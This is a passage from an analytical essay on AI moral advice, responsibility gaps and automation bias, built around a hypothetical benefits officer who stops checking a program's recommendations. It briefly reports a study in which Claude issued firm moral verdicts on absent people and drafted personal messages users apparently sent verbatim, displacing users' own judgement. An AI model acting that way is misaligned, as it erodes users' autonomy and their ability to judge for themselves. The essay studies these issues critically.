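| Value-open | Uncertain: it is slow and may leave her undecided | She does | Probably improves it |

No type does well on all three. Berber's explanation is that people turned to technology because moral education is slow and unreliable, but the system that best protects moral skill is itself a form of moral education. The substitutive type also carries the risk that its designers have a hidden agenda or that it has a flaw nobody can easily detect. The more superior it seemed, the less protection people would have against either.

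Berber counts the freedom to choose wrongly as part of self-direction. Persson and Savulescu imagined a "God machine" that reads everyone's intentions and changes them only when somebody is about to commit murder, rape or a similar evil. Critics objected that people would then deserve no credit for refraining. That objection hardly applies to a benefits office. If the officer used the freedom to choose wrongly, the mother would lose her home, and no office has a reason to protect its employees' freedom to wrong claimants.

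### Taking a moral view on trust

Even if the program's moral advice were good and the officer knew it, many philosophers would be uneasy about her simply adopting it, and this unease is much older than such software. Most people would take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but far fewer would accept that eating meat is wrong just because she said so. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony". Deference is believing such a claim because of who made it.

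Hills thinks that deference can give a person moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which consists of abilities. Suppose that the mother's excuse was good because her father depended on her day and night. An officer who understands this can

- follow someone else's explanation of why the excuse was good
- explain it in her own words
- conclude from the father's dependence that the excuse was good
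- reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a claimant who nursed a neighbour
- give the right reason when told that the mother's excuse was good
- give the right reason when told the answer in the neighbour's case.

A person cannot gain these abilities just by being told something, any more than she could learn to swim that way. Hills values them because they help a person judge new cases and let her do the right thing for the right reasons, which philosophers call morally worthy action. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds someone who gives correct change only because a person he trusts told him to. His motives may be good and his action is right, but he did not act on the reasons that make it right.

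Sliwa (2012, *In defense of moral testimony*) replies that people defer to others on moral questions all the time and are often wise to do so. A couple planning a wedding wonders whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents for more money. A student can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. The couple and the student each ask someone whose judgement they trust. The couple would gain money from one of the answers, and the student doesn't want to think badly of her friends, so an outsider may judge more accurately. Some people are also better at spotting unfairness or cruelty because they have met more of it, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

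Sliwa offers another explanation for the examples that make deference look odd. In one, a man watching a child drown phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. Sliwa argues that he disturbs us because he needs to ask, but that, given this need, phoning is the best thing he can do.

Hills accepts much of this. She thinks a fully virtuous person would rarely choose to defer, but that people with poor judgement may do better by following someone else. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and so ought to believe women who are better at recognising it. The two philosophers therefore disagree less about what Peter should do than about whether he has lost anything by having to defer.

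Sarah McGrath saw a larger puzzle in the same unease. In a 2011 passage that Sliwa quotes, McGrath reasons that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. If it does seem stranger, philosophers who believe in such facts need to explain why. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that deferring to a supposed moral expert seems suspicious in the same way as deferring to someone no better placed than oneself. Moral experts are hard to identify, since nobody accredits them and they disagree. But Hills points out that one needs only a person who is right about the question at hand, and that doubts about everyone's moral judgement apply to one's own as well.

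### When the adviser is a machine

Sliwa's point about bias seems to apply well to a machine. The program has no friends among the claimants and does not get tired or irritated. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI above humans at upholding moral rules that someone else had already settled, largely because they assumed that an AI has no ulterior motives. Earlier research had found that people generally resist letting AI make moral decisions. In the benefits office, the income limit is a settled rule, but someone still has to decide what counts as a "good reason".

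But a machine with no motives of its own can still serve the interests of the people who supply or use it. The office may want to save money and the supplier may want its contract renewed, but the officer can't see either motive on the screen. The couple planning a wedding can at least see whether their friend stands to gain from her advice.

The couple's trust in their friend's skill is harder to extend to the program. They have watched her handle awkward situations for years and could follow her reasons each time, but the officer has only seen the program get payslips right. A friend's blind spot also affects only the few people who ask her, whereas a program used in every benefits office would repeat its own everywhere, which is a drawback of the evenness its defenders want. When two officers disagree about nursing a parent, some family gets a worse decision by chance, but their colleagues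 also learn that the question is contested. If every office uses the same program, nobody may find out that people disagree about it.

Hills's concern applies equally to deferring to a machine, because it is about the person who defers. The officer receives more than pure testimony, since the program drafts a paragraph of reasons, but reading it exercises only the first ability on Hills's list. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) warn in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* that users may adopt beliefs and make decisions without adequate reasons. The officer could find out whether this has happened to her by covering the drafted paragraph in the next few files and writing her own.

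The critic who wants the better performer to decide can fairly reply that the mother needs somewhere to live, and that whether the officer's signature counts as morally worthy is of little use to her. But the officer's ability to judge new cases protects the next claimant, whose circumstances the program may handle badly in ways that only an officer who understands excuses would notice.

An adviser can also help without being trusted. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish between learning from an authority and learning by inspiration. Sonja can learn that it is raining because Rahij tells her, or because he points at the window and she looks. If he only points, his reliability hardly matters. In another example, a colleague keeps joking that a biologist has messed up her statistics. He means nothing by it, but the joke leads her to find a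 real mistake. An AI system could help in the same way without being sincere or an expert. Landes and colleagues therefore favour Socratic designs. In the benefits office, a program might show the officer the letter from the father's hospital and ask what difference the letter makes. This program would save the office much less time than one that recommends a cut.

### How good AI moral advice is

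In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Models have improved much since, so the philosopher would probably do no better today.

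These ratings measure what readers think of the advice, and readers may rate bad advice highly if it is well written. Even advice that is actually good would not prove moral competence, as May and the Google DeepMind researchers argued in *Nature*.

There is also some reason to distrust users' approval of an AI's moral advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI, for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, leading her to make value judgements that were not really her own, or getting her to act against her values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of this, but the rate was higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some conversations, Claude passed firm moral verdicts on people who were not there, or wrote delicate personal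 messages that users seemed to send word for word. The transcripts can't show what happened to those users afterwards. But users gave higher approval ratings to conversations that carried more of this risk, so they may rate moral advice highly even when the AI has taken over the judgement.

### Whether moral skill fades without practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave the standard argument for keeping people in practice. In a 2015 paper that Landes and colleagues quote, she wrote that moral skill develops through practice "under the right conditions and with sufficient opportunity for repetition". If machines take over the situations in which people practise, people lose that skill, which is known as moral deskilling. Losing the ability to read a map matters only if one needs to find the way without a satnav, but Vallor thinks moral skill is also valuable in itself, because it leads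 to a virtuous character. She thinks people would be "diminished as creatures" if they could not act justly or compassionately without a machine.

Ferdman develops this idea in *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem*, arguing that human capacities need practice, challenge and discernment to grow, and that some AI systems create conditions hostile to all three. Automating a repetitive task may do no damage, so on this view the office could safely automate the payslips. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that good judgement responds to features of a situation that nobody can write down as rules. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy combatant but miss the reasons why soldiers should hold their fire. They add that engineers would probably have coded such judgement if it could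 be written as rules. This argument is weaker than it looks, because engineers don't write a language model's responses as rules either, and the model learns from examples, as the officer did.

*From data to meaning*, an essay on nursing, repeats a warning that AI could end up "innovating us out of moral competence". It recalls Lois Forer, an American judge who resigned when sentencing guidelines overrode her capacity to deliberate. Her case did not involve AI, but sentencing guidelines are meant to make punishment more consistent, and people hope for the same from a program that judges excuses. Anyone who sides with Forer has to accept that letting judges deliberate makes sentences somewhat less consistent between defendants.

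All this assumes that moral skill does fade, and there is very little evidence either way. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 937 papers, 584 of them empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers were about recent AI, and these relied heavily on self-reports. The work it found on moral deskilling was mostly conceptual and narrative. The exception it describes is a quasi-experimental classroom study with a modest result, which the reviewers consider consistent with AI having displaced human contact and reflection. The review included only papers about harm, yet it found almost no measurements of damage to moral skill. It also did not grade the quality of individual studies.

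The best-known evidence of deskilling concerns clinical skill. After clinics introduced AI, their endoscopists found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures done without it, down from 28.4%, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Spotting a growth is also very different from making a moral judgement, such as how much an excuse should count. *Deskilling dilemma* warns that clinicians who rely too heavily on technology may become less able to notice when a recommendation conflicts with a patient's values. This is plausible, and a hospital could test it. Vallor's argument gives a good reason to look for moral deskilling, but nobody yet knows how common it is.

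### A population with fewer cooperators

Moral AI might also weaken morality without anyone losing a skill. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a population in which people meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect. Each person gets the highest material payoff by defecting while the other cooperates, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Selfish people care only about their own material payoff. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation for its own sake, and cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to do so. Nobody can see which type the other person is.

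Let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. Conditional cooperators get an extra benefit b from mutual cooperation. Without AI, they can sustain cooperation only if their share of the population is at least

κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S)

With invented payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and b = 3, κ is one half, so everyone defects if only 30% of people are conditional cooperators.

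If people instead act through AI agents that others can identify, a conditional cooperator can safely cooperate with anyone using a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate. An unconstrained AI leaves its user free to cooperate or defect. With the invented payoffs, the first person to adopt a moral AI gets 6 when she meets a conditional cooperator and nothing when she meets a selfish person, instead of a certain 1 from mutual defection. She therefore benefits if conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population. If they make up 30%, adopting a moral AI and not adopting one give a conditional cooperator the same expected payoff when 16% of the population uses moral AI.

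Selfish people exploit those users and earn an average material payoff of 1.64, against about 1.10 for conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher material payoffs becomes more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. Demand for moral AI falls too, until nobody uses it, so the cooperation it produces is temporary.

The model works through selection across a population, and no individual in it becomes less moral. It also assumes that people must deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, one possible outcome is that everyone adopts moral AI and shuns those who don't, which removes the pressure against cooperators. The model does not describe the relationship between a benefits officer and a claimant. But it does show why a tool that improves behaviour today may not keep doing so, which is easy to forget when comparing error rates.

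### Someone who bears the moral weight

Susienka's objection would stand even if the program were always right and nobody lost any skill. She argues that some people owe others a human decision because of their role, as a judge does to a defendant and a doctor to a patient. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses a life-saving treatment, the decision should be made and communicated by someone who appreciates what it means for that particular person. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. Someone who only reports a system's conclusion doesn't bear it, even if human experts would have reached the same one.

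The argument rests on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people are owed just because they are persons. In Susienka's view, this respect requires another moral agent to see the person and take them seriously as an equal. An AI system can pursue goals and react to its surroundings, but she denies that it can take up a responsibility. She also denies that equal treatment is enough. A court that used the same computer program to judge every defendant would treat them all equally, but no one would have recognised any of them.

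Susienka thinks decision-makers lose something too. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the man in front of her has an occasion to ask whether the law is right. If a program applies it, that question may not come up. Susienka draws on John Dewey, who thought democracy breaks down when people no longer feel "effective responsibility" for their society.

Some of Susienka's supporting claims are too strong. She writes that a statistical system judges people by things like their postcode, and that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. But doctors rightly use probabilities about individual patients every day, and a program that reads the mother's own letter takes more of her circumstances into account than an officer who doesn't open it. Claimants also may not want what Susienka says they are owed. If officers wrongly cut support in twice as many cases as the program would,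 some families lose their homes so that all of them can have a human decision, and a mother in that position might prefer the program.

The mother's preference would be less clear for the excuse, because there the office can't offer her a lower error rate, only a different judge. She may reasonably want the judge to be someone who could imagine nursing a father. Susienka's argument is most persuasive here, which fits her conclusion that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with public debate settling which ones.

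An office could try to satisfy her by having an officer approve whatever the program recommends. Susienka doubts that this would be enough, since people under pressure to conform rarely override a system. Her standard is also hard to meet without software. An officer with forty files to clear in a day can't bear the weight of forty decisions, even if the files are on paper. If claimants are owed an officer who bears that weight, the office has to give its officers enough time to do so.

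## Whether responsibility moves, disappears or stays with people

An officer who clears forty files a day will sign some wrong decisions. Suppose the mother's case is the one in four hundred in which the program still gets a household's income wrong. It counted a payslip twice, which put her recorded income over the limit. Her actual income never passed the limit, so she had nothing to report. The officer approved the cut without opening the file, and the family lost its flat. The mother wants to know who is responsible.

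When an AI program makes a mistake, some philosophers would say that perhaps nobody is responsible, because nobody had enough control over the program. Others hold that the people and institutions behind it remain responsible, even if it is hard to say which of them. There is also a worry that people will blame whoever was closest to the mistake.

### When nobody had enough control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument that responsibility can vanish. He starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals specify what they will do and so transfer control from the manufacturer to the operator. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes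 to arrive, and it falls into a hole. People would not blame the technician, and society would bear the cost.

Matthias argues that machines which learn while in use make such cases common. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who misses an important meeting as a result. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, because it could not have predicted what the lift would learn.

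The benefits office differs from the lift because an officer stands between the program and the family. Matthias considers such an arrangement in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer, where a human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this as a trivial solution because the program was meant for places without experts. If every machine could have a controlling expert, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". But the benefits office kept its expert when it bought the program, so on his own terms there is no responsibility gap as long as she verifies what the program recommends.

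However, he also thinks that people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them. An officer who no longer opens her files cannot supervise the program either, but the technology is not the cause, since anyone with the payslips could have found the mistake. Any gap in responsibility would come from how the office used the program. It could still be a real gap if her habit formed so gradually that neither she nor her manager ever knowingly did anything wrong.

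The supplier might say that it tested the program and disclosed the error rate. Matthias would reply that a statistic doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular error. That seems right about the mother's payslip, which nobody could have picked out in advance. But an office that decides 10,000 cases a year can expect the program to get about 25 incomes wrong. Whoever chose to run it unchecked could foresee that about 25 households would be affected, though not which ones, and can be responsible for taking that risk.

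*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* identifies two assumptions behind the gap argument: that neither designers nor users have the control or knowledge that would make them responsible, and that the system itself cannot be responsible. The paper defends the minority view that AI systems can be blameworthy. If that view is right, the mother could blame the program, but it is unclear what she would gain by it.

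### The people behind the program

The German Ethics Council holds that moral responsibility cannot move to software. It reserves moral responsibility for natural persons, who can change their surroundings actively, purposefully and in a controlled way. Holding software responsible would mean treating it as a person, which the Council considers inappropriate now and for the foreseeable future.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reach a similar conclusion with an argument that depends less on what programs can understand. Public authorities keep officials accountable partly through rewards and penalties, which work because people can't simply stop caring about losing their jobs or freedom. An engineer can make a program respond to penalties, but however well the program reasons, the engineer can just as easily remove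 that response or delete the program's memory of the penalties.

Even if only humans can be responsible, there may not be a person responsible for every harm. Coeckelbergh points out that it remains an open question which humans are responsible, and whether they always can be. The Council also admits that it is often hard to tell who is responsible and to what degree. It describes responsibility as a relation between five things: who is responsible, to whom, before what authority, for what, and under what norm. In the mother's case, several people could be responsible to her for different things, perhaps before a tribunal.

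| Who | For what | Under what norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The officer | Signing a cut without opening the file | The manual's rule that the officer decides |
| Her manager | Setting a target that left no time to read | The duty to give staff the means to do their work |
| The supplier | Releasing a version that could count a payslip twice | The contract and the promised error rate |
| The head of the office | Having no check that would find such errors | The office's duty to pay people what the law grants them |

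Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) goes further and denies that technology creates a gap at all, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes part of this process. Someone hurt by a friend's carelessness is upset and may say so, hoping for an apology and better behaviour. Such reactions and demands for reasons both help to identify who is responsible. If the mother asks why her support was cut, the officer has to find out, and so discovers the manager's target and the supplier's fault.

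Tigard's argument gives the mother good reason to expect that responsible people can be found, but finding them requires someone to keep asking. She may not complain, or she may accept the well-written paragraph that the program drafted. The process could then end before anyone learned about the payslip.

Schmitz and Bryson worry in particular about inquiries that stop at the software. They call an arrangement an "ethics sink" if it hides a responsibility gap because people mistakenly treat something as a moral agent. A letter telling the mother that "the system has determined" her entitlement would encourage that mistake. Schmitz and Bryson insist that ethics sinks are not an inevitable result of using AI, since somebody designs the letters, the records and the chain of approval. They propose three rules for public bodies:

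- keep clear and just lines of human accountability
- make sure that people can verify the system's outputs
- use AI only where it weakens neither the faithful execution of the law nor the long-term stability of the institution.

People can often verify a program's output without knowing how the program works. If a program highlights the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both documents and see whether it is right. In the same way, the officer could have added up the payslips. But such checks are not always feasible. The officer can read the program's assessment of an excuse, but has nothing to check it against. She may also be able to check any one of forty files but not all of them. Schmitz and Bryson are therefore too optimistic in thinking that such checks are always feasible in a bureaucracy if people can read the laws it applies and the decisions it produces.

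Bureaucracies moved responsibility around long before they used AI. Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain in which officials give up some of their freedom to act on their own convictions and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules, while elected politicians answer for the rules themselves. The bargain would protect an officer who correctly applied a harsh law to the mother. It protects the officer less when she signs a wrong sum, because her manual required her to decide.

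### Blame for the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2019 M. C. Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they could not really control. Schmitz and Bryson explain that such a person can suffer from punishment just as a properly accountable official can, but only the official has room to decide differently.

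Whether the benefits officer is a moral crumple zone depends on how she came to sign. If her manager set the target of forty files knowing that nobody could read so many, and disciplined her when the mother's case reached the newspapers, she takes the blame for her manager's decision about caseloads. But if she had ten files that day and spent the afternoon chatting, the same reprimand would be fair.

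Most real cases probably fall in between. Even an overloaded officer could have protested or written "not reviewed" on the form. She may deserve some blame, though much less than her manager. If the office punishes only her, it learns nothing useful, because her successor will have the same program and the same target.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed meaningful human control, a standard meant to keep people responsible for what automated systems do. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) summarises its two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. The tracing condition requires that someone along the chain understands the system well enough and is willing to take responsibility for its performance.

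One way to test tracking is to change a reason and see whether the decision changes with it. Suppose the mother really had gone over the income limit, and compare two versions of her file. In one she was nursing her father, and in the other she simply forgot to report. In the program's first year, the office would have treated these files differently, because the officer read them. Once the officer stops reading them, the result depends on the program. A version that only added up payslips would recommend a cut in both cases, while one that reads letters might tell them apart.

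Tracking can therefore continue when the officer stops judging, and may even improve if the program responds to reasons she would have missed. But the tracing condition fails. Her name is on the letter, so in a sense she accepts responsibility, but she no longer knows how the program handles excuses or what mistakes it makes. Someone else could still meet the condition, such as a head of department who studies the program's errors and agrees to answer for them, and responsibility would then have moved up the hierarchy.

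If nobody does so, tracing fails in every case she signs unread, including the hundreds the program gets right. The office has little reason to notice until a case like the mother's, where tracking also fails because nothing in the process responded to her real income.

The standard also leaves open whose reasons the system should track. Zeiser cites the philosopher Veluwenkamp, who distinguishes the reasons that motivate a particular person from those that ought to count for anyone. If the officer's own reasons matter, a program that weighs family duty differently than she does fails the standard, even when its weighting is defensible. For a benefit that the law grants, reasons that ought to count for anyone seem the better choice, but then the system can meet the standard without reflecting anything the officer thinks.

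### Being responsible, feeling responsible and being blamed

Zeiser asks when a decision is a person's own. In one example, a recruiter named Susan uses a program to rank applicants, without knowing how it weighs experience against other skills or a commitment to diversity. If she follows its ranking, her choice reflects value judgements that she never endorsed. Zeiser thinks this is true even if those judgements happen to match her own. Susan may still deserve blame for a bad choice that was not really hers, for instance if she was careless.

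Being responsible, being blamed and feeling responsible are also different things, and one can occur without the others. The manager who set the target may be largely responsible for the wrong cut, yet feel no guilt and receive no criticism. A colleague who read another file carefully but was deceived by a forged payslip may feel terrible about a mistake she could not have prevented. Psychologists can measure feelings and blame by asking people about them, but responsibility is harder to measure because it depends on what someone could have known and done.

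### Drone overseers with one option left

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how a restrictive AI system affects people's feeling of responsibility. In the experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. During each flight, a signal warned of a problem such as bad weather or a low battery. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing immediately. The person had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the person's group.

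In each of the first nine flights, only one action would save the drone, and the AI left that action available. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about why it happened. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so having one alternative was enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. According to the paper's abstract, neither did ratings of the AI's responsibility, but the results include a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

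People given only one action also decided faster and more accurately. The AI's selection of that action explains the accuracy, since pressing the only available button without watching the flight would have saved the drone all nine times. Reducing the choice from six actions to two brought no significant improvement. The only restriction that clearly improved results in this experiment was therefore the one that made people feel less responsible. A less reliable AI would sometimes have left them with only a wrong action, which would have reduced or erased the gain in accuracy.

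*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) had already reported other results from the same experiment. People given only one action felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people given a choice, and the difference grew over the ten flights. Among those with a choice, people who felt more autonomous chose correctly more often, though success may have made them feel more autonomous. The paper also mentions a study of loan officers whose main work had become entering data and telling applicants what an AI had decided. Some of them began manipulating the data to regain influence over the decisions.

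Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn against pseudo-choices, which give people something to select but no way to prevent harm. The tenth flight gives more support to the warning. Nobody in any group could have saved that drone, yet people who could choose between several actions felt more responsible for losing it, apparently just because they seemed to have a choice.

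The groups also had different experiences before the final crash. People with only one available action had seen it succeed repeatedly, so a failure suggested that the AI was at fault. Many of the others had already crashed drones by choosing badly, so they had more reason to suspect themselves.

The benefits officer is in a similar position to people with one action, since she can accept or reject the program's recommendation. Drone overseers rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions, but rejecting them all could not save the drone, whereas rejecting a cut would have kept the family in its flat. The officer has a real alternative and may keep feeling responsible for her decisions long after she has stopped reading the files, so an office could not treat that feeling as evidence that she still judges the cases herself.

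### Human partners and AI partners

Other people may hold her responsible whatever she feels. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four online experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans in a team with either a human colleague or an AI system. Some participants imagined that they were the employee. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, but not which member had caused it.

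Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the employee's average share, with two rows each for the second and fourth experiments.

| The team's mistake | Whom participants judged | Share with an AI partner | Share with a human partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial information | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
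| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that clients could not repay | Themselves | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
| Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, participants held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was a human, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues found this surprising, because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. In the second experiment, participants thought the AI was less free to act independently than a human colleague, and this statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. In the fourth, participants' views of how much of a mind the partner had did not explain the effect.

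The scale may explain part of the result. Participants could divide responsibility only between the two team members, so they could not assign any to the bank, the supplier or a manager, or say that nobody was responsible. Anyone who agrees with the German Ethics Council that software can't be responsible would have to move the slider towards the employee, even if they didn't think she had done anything wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the rational answer when nobody knows who made the mistake, but this assumes that an AI system can bear half the responsibility. Without that assumption, the results can't show whether participants assigned the employee too much responsibility. The researchers also did not preregister the experiments, and all the scenarios involved imaginary loan teams.

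The drone and loan experiments are compatible because they compare different things. Faas and colleagues changed how much choice an AI left people, while Nyilasy and colleagues changed whether the partner was an AI and said little about how much choice the employee had. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if the human had to follow a fixed procedure, but they did not test this. If it did not reverse, an officer with almost no choice could feel little responsibility for a wrong cut and still receive most of the blame, becoming a moral crumple zone.

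Neither experiment could establish how responsible anyone actually was, since no participant could prevent the drone's final crash and the loan scenarios never revealed who made the mistake. To determine responsibility in the mother's case, an investigator would have to find out whether the officer had time to open the file, whether the duplicate payslip was easy to spot, who set the target of forty files, and who knew how often the program got incomes wrong. The investigator could not learn these things from the officer's feelings of guilt or her colleagues' opinions of her.

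## Whether people judge less as systems improve

The benefits officer who read fewer files as her program improved is a hypothetical example, and few researchers have tested whether real people do the same. To test this, they would have to give some people a better system than others, or change a system while people use it, and then measure how carefully people work. In most experiments, researchers keep the system's quality fixed, plant some wrong or one-sided advice, and count how many people accept it. These experiments show that people defer to a system, but don't show whether they defer more as it improves.

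### Steady automation and better automation

The best-known early experiment is in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Volunteers in a simplified flight simulator kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They were also supposed to catch any faults the routine missed. For some volunteers, the routine caught the same share of faults throughout. For others, it alternated every ten minutes between catching seven in eight and just over half. Volunteers with the alternating routine caught about 82% of the faults it missed, compared with about 33% for those with the steady routine.

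Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught most of the faults that the automated routine missed, even when its reliability was steady. So steadiness made people inattentive only when other tasks competed for their attention. The experiment mainly compared steady with changing reliability, rather than good with bad automation, so it doesn't directly show that improvement makes people careless. It does suggest that an officer would be most likely to stop checking once her program had become consistently reliable and she had a queue to clear.

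Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, came closer to testing the effect of improvement. He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for the applicants' mathematical ability. The applicants had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter a high-quality AI, a lower-quality one or none. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and followed its recommendations more often. Their assessments were also less accurate than those of recruiters with the weaker AI, who stayed more alert. This fits Athey and colleagues' prediction that an employer may get better decisions with a less reliable AI.

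Of the experiments described here, this one gives the most direct evidence that a better system makes people work less carefully. But it compared different recruiters, and no recruiter's AI improved during the experiment. The recruiters also worked on questions with known answers, such as someone's score in mathematics, rather than moral judgements, such as whether a mother had a good reason for reporting her income late.

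### An AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, made an AI worse during use rather than better. They recruited 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal using an AI's recommendations. The instructions said that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier validation, but the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

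Participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block of ten and 58% in the last. They had not become worse at hearing heart murmurs, as half of them answered once before seeing the recommendation, and the accuracy of those answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. After the first block, participants did better than the AI but worse than people did without it. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer matched the AI's. Participants therefore accepted wrong advice, or made the same mistake themselves, in about four cases out of ten.

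In the first block, participants had the opposite problem: they must have overturned some correct recommendations, since accepting every recommendation would have scored 90%. The checking model included such mistakes, which can cancel much of the benefit of human review.

Asking people to judge before they see the advice is a form of cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help participants notice and reject wrong recommendations, but it did not improve their accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% of their final answers right, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. That gap may be due to chance, since it is less than twice its standard error of about seven points. But judging first did not protect participants from the faulty AI, because their final answers in that block were less accurate than their initial ones.

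Participants who judged first may have given up correct answers because they had lost confidence in them. As the AI got worse, they became less sure of their initial answers, although these were as accurate as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the AI was wrong every time by the end. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to question themselves instead of the system.

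After the experiment, 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. This matters for the argument that a practised officer would start checking again if her program's accuracy fell, because many of these participants could classify heart sounds well without help, yet most did not realise they had a reason to rely less on the AI.

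The experiment can't show whether a long period of good performance would have made participants trust the AI more. It tested a decline in performance, and participants saw only ten mostly correct recommendations rather than three years of them. They worked in a quiet room with isolated recordings and no patient to examine, and the blocks always came in the same order. Real malfunctions are also rarely so complete, and a doctor on a busy ward has less time to notice that something is wrong.

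### Planted errors and hidden motives

The psychologists Mosier and Skitka described automation bias in 1996, and researchers have since often tested for it by planting errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to the health newsletter AI-Rx, the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. They then diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of them received suggestions without errors, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

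AI-Rx concludes that training does not prevent automation bias, because trained physicians still anchored on confident recommendations. The study can show that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but all of them had taken the course, so it can't show how much the training reduced the bias, if at all. The comparison group also received correct advice instead of no advice. A physician who ignored a wrong suggestion would still have had less help than a colleague who received a correct one, so a difference between the groups could reflect both the effect of wrong advice and the lack of correct advice.

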